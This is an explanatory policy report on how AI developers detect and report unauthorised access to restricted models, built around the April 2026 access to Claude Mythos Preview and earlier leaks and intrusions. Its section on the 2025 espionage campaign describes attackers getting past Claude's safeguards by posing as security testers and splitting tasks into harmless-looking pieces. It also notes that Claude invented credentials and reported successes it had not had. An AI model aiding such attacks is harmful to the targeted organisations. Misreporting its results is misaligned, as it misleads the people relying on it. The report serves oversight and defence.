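# Notification and coordinated response when a restricted AI model is accessed without authorisation

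## What a restricted model is and what a notification system has to settle

A restricted model is an AI model that its developer lets only selected people or organisations use. When someone gains access without authorisation, the developer or one of its contractors or customers usually holds the evidence. Makers of software that the model can attack, rival AI companies or a government may want to respond, but they can do so only if someone tells them. Notification means telling a government body, an industry body or an affected party that an incident has happened.

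Anthropic, a US AI company, announced a restricted model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with the model, explains why the model is not on general sale. With little human steering, Mythos Preview found zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases it turned them into working attacks. In outside tests, it also completed a simulated intrusion into a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. It failed on a simulated industrial control network, and the networks it beat lacked many of the defences found in real ones. But the ability to find flaws is as useful to attackers as to the people fixing them, so Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that confine its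 use to cybersecurity. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, summarised the company's case as a need to give the software industry time to prepare.

### How permitted users reach the model

In a partner programme, the developer picks the users. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* began with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 further organisations. These organisations, more than fifty in total, could reach Mythos Preview by four routes: Anthropic's own API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The employees, contractors and access keys inside each organisation add further points of access.

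Contractors further increase the number of people who can reach a restricted model. A vendor environment is the set of accounts and machines an outside firm uses to work for its client. If the firm's staff can reach the model from there, so can anyone who takes over one of their accounts. The reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 went through a vendor environment, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*.

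Users must apply to join a trusted-access scheme. In OpenAI's version, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company vets applicants and then loosens the automatic filters that make its models refuse security-related requests. In August 2026 OpenAI divided the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on a set of requests for advanced attack techniques. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote and ran the test, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they give an idea of how much more an outsider could do with someone else's Red account.

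Unauthorised access is use of a model, or entry to the systems that hold it, by someone the developer has not permitted. Under OpenAI's terms, that person may have stolen access or been given it by a legitimate customer, because approved customers may not resell their access, relay it or extend it to third parties.

A developer sometimes restricts a way of running a model rather than a separate model. On its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic explains that Mythos 5.2, which it reserves for vetted organisations, and Fable 5.2, which it offers more broadly, are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas.

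### Three kinds of unauthorised access

The most easily reversed kind of unauthorised access is use through an interface. The model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the intruder sends it requests using a stolen key, a shared login or a contractor's account. The developer can stop this by revoking the credentials, but an intruder can still use anything the model has already produced, such as an attack program. Anthropic's safeguards on Mythos Preview would not have prevented the model from writing one. Anthropic monitored requests with classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious content, but chose not to block what they flagged so that its partners could work freely.

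Cloud platforms and partners that learn of this kind of access can still close accounts and search their own logs for the same intruder. If the stored requests show which software the intruder was probing, its maker can rush out a patch. That is possible only if the requests are still stored. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for its Mythos models, but it lets some customers keep an older arrangement under which it retains nothing.

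Copying the weights is a much worse loss. Whoever copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer, who then has no credentials to revoke and can't see the requests. The thief can also remove safety constraints from the copy, a risk that CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes for models whose developers publish the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND warned that a thief could abuse a stolen model almost without restraint. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, someone who copied the weights behind Fable would presumably have the restricted version too. A reporting rule that covered only withheld models might miss that theft.

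As of December 2025, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts. The review also cites work suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Nobody can recall a copy once it has spread, but outsiders could look for it and make it less useful. Police and intelligence services could trace the thief, and a cloud company could check whether one of its customers was running the stolen model. Software makers could speed up their patches, and the developer could give more defenders access to the same model. A warning is probably most useful in the first hours, when the copy may still be on a rented server that someone can seize.

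An intruder may also steal secrets from a company's systems without obtaining a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines one class of such secrets, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 ways of getting at this knowledge, which is held in code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Experts consulted for the study rated human routes, such as a careless conversation, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a stolen method could save a rival years.

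A competitor that learns a stolen method cannot unlearn it, but other AI companies, once warned, can check whether the same intruder has accessed their systems, and a government can investigate the espionage. A developer of cyber models also knows of unpatched software flaws, which outsiders can make useless to an intruder by fixing them. OpenAI reported in August that it had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 vulnerabilities in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges, and that it was still working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix them. If an intruder had read that list, the kernel's maintainers would have most needed to know.

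### Seven questions for any notification system

Public disclosure tells everyone about an incident, including the intruder, while notification can be confidential, as when a company reports to a ministry. An incident can also become public without notification if a newspaper reports it and no company has told the authorities. In a coordinated response, several organisations act on shared information, for example by revoking access, warning defenders and speeding up patches. Notification doesn't guarantee such a response, because a government office may receive a report on time and have neither the staff nor the authority to act on it.

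Whether notification leads to a useful response depends on the answers to seven questions.

1. What triggers a report? The trigger is the event, as a rule defines it, that creates a duty to notify. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared existing definitions and found that most of the policy-oriented ones depend on harm that has already happened. A stranger who uses a restricted model and damages nothing has caused a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and many rules would not count it.
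2. When does the reporting clock start, and how long does it run? "Discovery" can mean the first alert or the end of an internal investigation, and weeks may lie between them.
3. Who receives the report? A regulator can penalise the developer, a cyber-defence agency can warn likely targets, and an industry body can pass technical details to other firms. Few recipients can do all of this.
4. What must the report contain? The European Commission's template asks for little about causes at first and leaves the root cause to a final report, as Sidhu and colleagues describe, while the proposals from the OECD and from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology seek a full analysis from the outset. After an intrusion the staged approach looks better, since on the first day a developer may not know whether it has lost an account or the weights.
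5. What protects the reporter? A company that reports an intrusion hands over evidence of its own failure, which regulators, litigants and competitors would all like to have. An employee who reports over the company's head risks dismissal.
6. Whom does the recipient tell? Partners, software makers, other AI developers and foreign governments may each need some of the information, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely.
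7. Who has the duty or the power to act? Closing an account, ordering a company to preserve its logs and patching a browser are jobs for different organisations, and a rule may assign none of them.

### Why a fast clock does not cure slow detection

Suppose that an intruder takes over a contractor's account on 1 March and uses a restricted model every day. Nobody notices until 1 June, when a partner asks about requests that it never sent. The law requires a report within 72 hours of discovery, and the developer reports on 4 June, 95 days after the access began. If the legislature cut the limit to 24 hours, the report would arrive on 2 June, only two days earlier. Under either deadline, if the developer keeps requests for only 30 days, the record of what the intruder asked before 2 May is already gone when the access is discovered.

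Starting the clock at the moment of access would be no better, because the developer would break the rule before it knew it had anything to report. Slow detection has to be addressed separately, through duties to monitor use and keep logs, and a channel for partners and strangers to raise the alarm. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services. Those incidents were not specifically intrusions, so the figure is only weak evidence of how much automated monitoring might miss here. A simpler measure is to ask for both the date an incident started and the date someone detected it, as the European Commission's template does, so that the recipient can at least see the delay.

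### Voluntary governance and legal duties

Voluntary governance consists of commitments, frameworks and sharing arrangements that no law requires a developer to follow. A company can also restrict a model when its own written rules do not require it to. Anthropic states that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks from its models.

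That policy is an example of a published safety framework, which a company writes for itself and can revise. Twelve companies published such frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The grades measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that was graded. The study also found that companies reserve discretion with phrases like "may consider", so outsiders cannot tell whether they have kept their word. This finding is directly relevant to notification. Some commitments had also weakened between versions without a clear justification.

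A signed commitment is a promise that a company makes to or jointly with others, such as a government or a group of developers. The company cannot change the shared text alone, and the other parties can object to a breach, but they will struggle to enforce the promise in court unless it is also a contract. A statutory duty comes from legislation, which can specify what triggers a notification, when it is due, who receives it and the penalty for failing to send it, whether or not the developer agrees.

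Some arrangements mix these forms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers sign it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI developers, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. How much a regulator can enforce under such a law depends on the framework's wording. A regulator can check whether a company kept a promise to report within 24 hours, but has almost nothing to enforce if the company undertook only to "consider notifying authorities where appropriate".

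## The April 2026 access to Claude Mythos Preview

A small private online group reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. The public learned of this from the press two weeks later. Early public information came mainly from an anonymous source, a few sentences from an Anthropic spokesperson and a California bulletin that drew on news reports. Anthropic published a fuller account in August, but it is not certain that this account concerns the same group.

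### The announcement on 7 April

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, the date on the model's system card. It put up $100 million in usage credits for the programme and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, according to a passage of the announcement quoted in the online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*.

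Anthropic withheld the model because of the danger of misuse, which two of its test results illustrate. The Next Web describes a trial in which Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for flaws that would let them run code on someone else's machine. They left it overnight and had complete, working attacks in the morning. The model also combined four browser flaws into an attack that broke out of two layers of isolation, which would normally take an expert months. Defenders also used the model. Mozilla announced on 21 April that it had used it to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

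The overnight trial is the result most relevant to what followed. If engineers without security training could get working attacks from the model, hobbyists who gained access to it might have done so too.

### What the group told Bloomberg

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) appeared on 21 April at 9:41 pm UTC. It relied on documents and on a person familiar with the matter, who requested anonymity for fear of reprisal. According to this person, a handful of users in a private forum gained access on 7 April and had used the model regularly since. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model at that moment, but not of when the access began, what the group had done earlier or whether anyone else had gained access the same way.

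The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to gather information about unreleased AI models. To reach Mythos Preview, it relied on one member's work for an Anthropic contractor and inferred where the model was hosted from what it knew of Anthropic's earlier practice. Some of that knowledge came from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

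Accounts differ on how much the contractor's access contributed. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the member's credentials, while The Next Web reports only that someone at a contractor appears to have been at least partly involved. If the credentials were valid, the group's requests may have looked much like a contractor's ordinary work, and automated monitoring would have had little to detect.

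Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group used the model for "building simple websites". The group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, and its members described themselves as curious. They had an obvious reason to sound harmless, but no public evidence contradicts them, and people planning an attack would have been foolish to give a reporter a demonstration.

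That reasoning offers much less reassurance about anyone else who might have got in, because an intruder with worse intentions would have kept quiet. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum had reached the model, China already had too. He gave no evidence for this. He argued more convincingly that a leak was close to inevitable because thousands of people across the companies in the programme probably had access.

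### What Anthropic confirmed in April

On 21 April, Anthropic told AFP that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model through a vendor's environment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. It added that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that environment. Bloomberg's source, rather than Anthropic, provided the start date, the size of the group and the claim that the use was harmless.

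Anthropic did not name the vendor, but Daily Sabah describes its vendors as a small number of outside firms that help with model development. The group therefore seems to have got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers rather than a Glasswing partner, in which case choosing partners more carefully would not have kept it out.

Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic has not confirmed this or, as far as the public record shows, specifically denied it. Anthropic's statement and the source's claim could both be true. If several unreleased models were available in the same vendor environment, the group could have used them all without touching Anthropic's core systems or going beyond the vendor. The live demonstration supports the claim about Mythos Preview, but the published accounts mention no comparable proof for the other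 models.

### The California bulletin of 28 April

A week after Bloomberg's report, California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, published a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), for public bodies and their partners. According to the bulletin, Anthropic said it had revoked the access and had no other access control concerns. Cal-CSIC did not say when the access was revoked or whether Anthropic had given it the statement directly. If the statement was accurate, the access had ended by 28 April, and possibly much earlier.

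Cal-CSIC wrote in its bulletin that three individuals had gained access. It attributed this to "open-source reporting", meaning publicly available accounts, but did not identify which one. Bloomberg had written of a handful, which is consistent with three, but the bulletin does not confirm the number because the state agency was repeating it from the press.

The centre also gave 14 April as the date Anthropic released the preview to its partners, but the correct date is almost certainly 7 April. The system card is dated 7 April and lists corrections made on 8 April, and Bloomberg reported that the group gained access on the day of the announcement. A 14 April release would halve the time between release and publication, and would mean the group had access a week before the partners did.

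Cal-CSIC's bulletin gave sensible, general advice, much the same as a water utility or county office would have received without the break-in. It told readers to enforce multi-factor authentication immediately and, within 30 to 90 days, to shorten patching times and check their dependence on outside service providers. It did not name the vendor, describe the intruders' requests or list any software they had probed. Cal-CSIC said the news did not change its assessment of the model's abilities, but showed that preview environments and vendor portals were part of the risk.

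### Anthropic's later statements

Anthropic's August Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, describes an incident that looks very similar to the one Bloomberg reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the incident without connecting it to Bloomberg's story.

| | The group in Bloomberg's report | The incident in the August Risk Report |
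|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic learned of it | "A report", of unstated origin | An outside tip in April |
| People | A handful of forum users, one of whom worked for a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Route | A contractor's access and a guess at the model's location | A flaw that gave the contractors an API key |
| Models | Mythos Preview and, by the group's account, other unreleased ones | Mythos Preview and others outside the contractors' assigned work |
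| Duration | From 7 April until about the time of publication | Roughly two weeks for Mythos Preview, several weeks for the route as a whole |
| End | Revoked by 28 April | Contained within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning of it |

These are probably the same incident. The month, the model, the involvement of contractors and the two weeks all match, and the accounts of the route could differ because the two parties knew different things about it. But Bloomberg's group seems to have included people who were not contractors, and obtaining an API key through a flaw may not be the same as making a well-informed guess. If the incidents were separate, outsiders or contractors gained access to the restricted model twice in one month.

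On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group still had access, which may seem to conflict with containment in 90 minutes. But he was relaying a Bloomberg report from 21 April, so his article does not establish that the access was still open on the 23rd.

Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the core networks in the August incident, according to The Next Web's summary. The contractors did use Mythos Preview without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. The same document revealed that, for eleven months, the biological classifiers neither blocked requests nor recorded suspicious ones for review on the platforms where outside workers rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and outside vendors had vetted those people. The figure shows how many people had access through vendors and how little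 of the vetting Anthropic did itself, but it is not a count of those who could reach Mythos Preview.

Anthropic reviewed the logs of the contractors' use and judged the risk low, according to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, but worries more about distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also notes that the Risk Report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. The incident appears in its section on chemical and biological weapons, so the low rating does not clearly cover cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

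Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of people abusing the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026. All of the cases involved models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. This is consistent with the group's claim that it attacked nobody with Mythos Preview, but it is weak evidence because the report presents only a selection of cases.

Anthropic filed for a share offering on 26 October 2026, and companies must warn investors about serious business risks in such filings. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft of models and intellectual property. It also disclosed incidents in which its own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated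 news report, covers both disclosures but does not mention the April access. This does not establish that Anthropic left the incident out of the filing, because the article is short and the filing runs to 335 pages without the financial statements, according to Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026).

### Who knew before 21 April

No public evidence suggests that Anthropic detected the access itself. Its spokesperson said in April that it was investigating "a report", and its August account, if it concerns the same incident, credits an outside tip. The tip may have come from Bloomberg, since reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish, or from a forum member or someone else who had heard about the access. Anthropic was monitoring the model and had limited it to selected users, but neither measure seems to have alerted the company.

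There is also no public record of Anthropic telling a government agency about the access before Bloomberg's report. The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) mentions that the company had briefed the government, but that briefing was about what the model could do. An official at the briefing would have known why unauthorised access might be dangerous, but might not have known that any had happened.

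The lack of a record does not prove that nobody was told, because companies often notify agencies in confidence and neither side has to publish anything afterwards. The California bulletin is also weak evidence that nobody was told. Cal-CSIC may have cited Reuters for the incident because it had no better source, but it marked the bulletin for unrestricted sharing and would presumably have left out any confidential report. The bulletin also links to the state's channel for reporting frontier AI safety incidents, so California had an office ready to receive a report, whether or not the law required Anthropic to send one.

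Anthropic had a reason to be wary of volunteering bad news to the federal government. It was suing the Department of Defense, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk, and the dispute centred on how safely the company's AI could be controlled. The Next Web judged that the unauthorised access would help Anthropic's critics in the administration and complicate its case in court. The same circumstances could also have been a reason to tell officials early, since a concealed breach would look worse than a reported one. Nothing published shows which reason mattered more to the company, or whether anyone there knew early enough to have the choice.

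Some authorities seem to have begun work only after the story became public. Jungco reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the Reserve Bank of Australia said it was consulting regulators and government agencies about the implications for the financial system.

### The fourteen days

Bloomberg's article appeared on 21 April, 14 days after the reported first access on 7 April, and Cal-CSIC's bulletin followed seven days later. Neither Anthropic's April statement nor The Next Web's account of the Risk Report gives the day on which the company learned of the access. That is the most important date in the sequence, because every deadline that runs from discovery depends on it.

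Under a rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery, Anthropic's report would have been due on 24 April if it first heard of the access on 21 April. That is 17 days after the access began and three days after the press reported it. If Anthropic heard on 14 April, the report would have been due on 17 April, four days before publication, and an agency could have used that time to ask questions in private. The later discovery date is somewhat more likely because, according to the August account, Mythos Preview was exposed for roughly two weeks and the route was closed on the day Anthropic learned of it. Two weeks from the announcement on 7 April is about 21 April. But some partners had the model before the announcement, so the exposure could have begun earlier.

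If the two accounts describe the same incident, the access went undetected for almost all of its fourteen days. Containment took at most an hour and a half, less than half of one per cent of that time. A tip on the second day would have cut the exposure by more than 80%, far more than a faster response by Anthropic could have.

An earlier warning would also have helped other companies. The *Financial Review* noted, in a passage that Jungco quotes, that AI developers commonly hire outside contractors for tasks such as testing models. A rival that used the same vendor could therefore have checked its own accounts there. With the vendor's name still unpublished, such a rival could not tell from the news coverage that it had anything to check.

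### What CISA could judge without the model

Axios reported on 21 April that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend critical infrastructure, had no access to Mythos Preview and was not part of Project Glasswing. Tech Brew, which relays the report, adds that the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, was already using the model and that the White House was reportedly working on a version for other agencies. So when Bloomberg's article appeared, the agency responsible for warning power companies and hospitals could not try the model itself.

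This limited what CISA could find out independently. It could not test how quickly a beginner could get a working attack on the software that American utilities run, or check whether the company's published results held up against well-defended networks. It could read the system card, question Glasswing partners or ask the National Security Agency, but all of this information would have been second-hand, and the extent of the danger was disputed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competitor, but Lindner, who does not, was also unsure how much of the danger was real. If someone had told CISA about the group on 7 April, it would have depended largely on others to judge how serious the incident was.

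With only an account on the model, however, CISA could not have fully assessed how much harm this group could do. It could have established that the model was able to write an attack program, but not whether the group had made one. The harm also depended on what the group had asked for and received, and the evidence of that was in logs held by Anthropic or its vendor. CISA could have searched those logs for requests about particular software and warned the makers, even without an account. For dealing with this group, the logs would probably have been more useful to CISA than a place in Project Glasswing.

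## Earlier leaks and intrusions, and who was told

AI companies had lost secrets and models before April 2026, and in the best-documented cases they largely decided for themselves whom to tell.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. The public learned of this on 4 July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two people familiar with the incident. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters, whose summary appears in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024).

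The hacker read an online forum where employees discussed their latest work but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* adds that the intrusion is not thought to have exposed training data, algorithms, results or customer data. The hacker therefore stole know-how, but nobody has published the forum posts, so outsiders cannot judge how much a competitor could have learned from them.

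OpenAI's executives told the board about the breach, and they told employees at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that they did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. A newspaper article reported the breach about fifteen months after the staff meeting.

### OpenAI's reasons for silence

The executives reportedly decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. That was a fair reason not to notify customers, but it had little bearing on whether to call the FBI, because the secrets belonged to OpenAI and their loss could have affected national security even if no customer was harmed. Other AI companies might also have wanted a warning.

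The executives also reportedly believed that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but they reached that view without asking the agencies best placed to check it. Even a hacker without such ties can sell or publish what he steals. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* reports that some employees worried that if a private individual could breach OpenAI's systems, foreign adversaries could too. The breach prompted one of these employees, Leopold Aschenbrenner, to send the board a memo about the company's security.

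The lack of a clear legal duty to report must have made it easier for OpenAI to stay silent, though the news accounts do not quote the company as saying it had no such duty. American breach-notification laws mostly protect personal data, and in 2023 no US statute written for AI developers covered a theft of this kind. California has since passed SB 53, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, though the theft of forum posts would probably not count as one.

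A better argument for keeping an intrusion from the public is that publicity can draw more attackers before the company has repaired its defences. The company can still report to the FBI in confidence, and OpenAI had already trusted its whole staff with the news.

A few weeks before the New York Times article, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency until February 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. He would presumably know whom in government to call about an intrusion, but his appointment did not oblige the company to call anyone.

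### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model with 65 billion parameters in its largest version, and let approved researchers download the weights. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a network where users share files directly with one another, so Meta could not have kept the leak quiet. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley described these events in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023).

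Because Meta had handed over the files themselves, it depended on every approved researcher to keep them private. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used against public release. They also asked whether Meta had sent takedown notices, tracked misuse or considered offering the model through an API instead. They said in a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), that the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal".

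The senators did not ask whether Meta had told a government agency that the weights had leaked. They mostly treated the leak as a foreseeable result of a careless release, and they put the word "leak" in quotation marks. Their criticism has some merit, since a company that gives complete files to many outsiders should expect one of them to pass the files on. But they wrote to Meta roughly three months after the leak, too late for any reply to help recover the model.

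Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat. In July 2023 Meta offered the next version, Llama 2, for general download, so it evidently did not take the leak as a reason to keep its weights private.

In January 2024 someone posted a model called Miqu online, which was based on Llama 2. Users speculated that it came from Mistral, a French AI company, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on the social network X on 31 January (TechBriefly, 2024). He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer to whom Mistral had given early access.

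Mensch played down the leak, describing Miqu as an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". He had an interest in doing so, and the model was better than he made it sound. The Decoder reported that in most early tests by users it equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly available model. On one benchmark it came second only to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Still, Mistral does not seem to have treated the leak as an emergency. Mensch himself appears to have started a thread on the model's Hugging Face download page titled *Might consider attribution*, which suggests that he wanted credit rather than removal. Users replied with jokes and requests for the full-precision weights.

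### What each company could undo

OpenAI could shut the hacker out and tighten access to its forum, but the hacker would still know what they had read. Its best remaining defence was to find out which projects the hacker had read about.

Meta could ask websites to remove LLaMA, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it. The senators said that a developer can update a model it runs centrally when people abuse it, but that a model that has reached the public "will always be available to bad actors".

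Mistral had two modest protections. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its numbers had been shortened to save space, which usually lowers quality somewhat. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company work out whose copy has leaked. Mistral may have used it to trace the leak to a customer's employee, though VentureBeat does not report how the company found out. A watermark can perhaps deter future leakers too, but it does not stop strangers from running the file. After the April 2026 incident, by contrast, Anthropic could revoke the intruders' access.

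A confidential report to a government would have added little in the LLaMA and Mistral cases. Anyone could see that the weights were public, and the models were far less dangerous than Mythos Preview. The senators worried mainly about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. For example, they noted that LLaMA would write a letter asking for money in the name of someone's son.

The people who spread LLaMA and Miqu wanted others to have the models. A spy would keep a stolen copy private, so a report from the developer would matter much more.

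### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude models, through the programming tool Claude Code, to run a spying campaign. Claude Code was generally available, so this was not unauthorised access to a restricted model. The hackers had ordinary customer accounts and broke the terms of use by using them for spying.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. According to Anthropic, the hackers tried to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. A human operator chose a target, and Claude then scouted its network, looked for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted through the stolen data. The operator stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack. The hackers got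 past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces across many accounts.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. In a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) noted that the operators still had to check the results, because Claude invented credentials and reported successes it had not had.

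Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified for the company at a hearing on 17 December 2025, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and "coordinated with authorities". It also took steps to pass technical traces of the attack to partners, including other AI developers with which it had agreements to share threat information. Nothing in the reports of the 2023 OpenAI intrusion suggests that OpenAI warned its competitors in this way.

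Anthropic was confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. Graham cited the network the hackers used to disguise their connections, their choice of targets and their working hours, which followed the Chinese working day, lunch breaks and national holidays. An investigator can find such patterns in a long campaign, but a thief who only copied some forum posts might leave much less evidence. This is a further reason to be cautious about OpenAI's belief that its hacker had no government backing.

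Both companies' decisions are consistent with an informal rule that a developer calls the authorities if outsiders have been harmed or a foreign state seems to be involved. Anthropic's case met both conditions, and by OpenAI's account its own met neither. A case in which a hobbyist quietly used a restricted model would also meet neither, however dangerous the model.

### The question from Senators Hassan and Ernst

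On 2 December 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates federal cybersecurity policy (U.S. Senate, 2025). They asked when Anthropic had notified his office or one of the agencies it works with, which agencies had joined the response, whether the hackers had targeted US government bodies or contractors, and whether he knew of similar cases. Cybersecurity Dive covered the letter, in which the senators requested answers by 9 January 2026. Cairncross does not appear to have published a reply.

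If Anthropic detected the campaign around 15 September and contacted the authorities within the ten days Graham described in his testimony, the authorities knew by about 25 September, some seven weeks before the public did. The delay could have been as long as 24 days if counted from the first confirmed attack. The company may have called on any of the ten days, so there is no way to tell whether it would have met a 72-hour deadline.

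It is also unclear which US agency Anthropic told. In his written statement, Graham confirmed that the company shared information about the threat with the US government, but he did not name an agency. When Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security deserved thanks for working with Anthropic, Graham replied that he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. Representative Dale Strong asked what the department and CISA could see of such incidents, and Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. Graham runs a testing team and may not have handled the contact with the government. The written answers printed with the hearing do not identify the agency either, because the only question to him was about quantum computing.

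Graham repeatedly called for better channels between AI developers and the government. When asked whether information was moving fast enough, he said sharing "should always happen faster and more". In his written answer, he urged Congress to set up formal channels modelled on those for critical infrastructure. If such a channel recorded the date each report arrived, an official could look it up to answer the senators' first question.

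## Government and industry bodies a developer can alert

The formal federal channel that Graham asked Congress for does not yet exist, but a developer that discovers an intrusion can already report it to several agencies and industry bodies. All of them accept voluntary reports, but no law requires any of them to act on one.

### CISA and the FBI

Under long-standing US policy, CISA helps the victims of a cyberattack and warns others at risk, while the FBI looks for the culprit.

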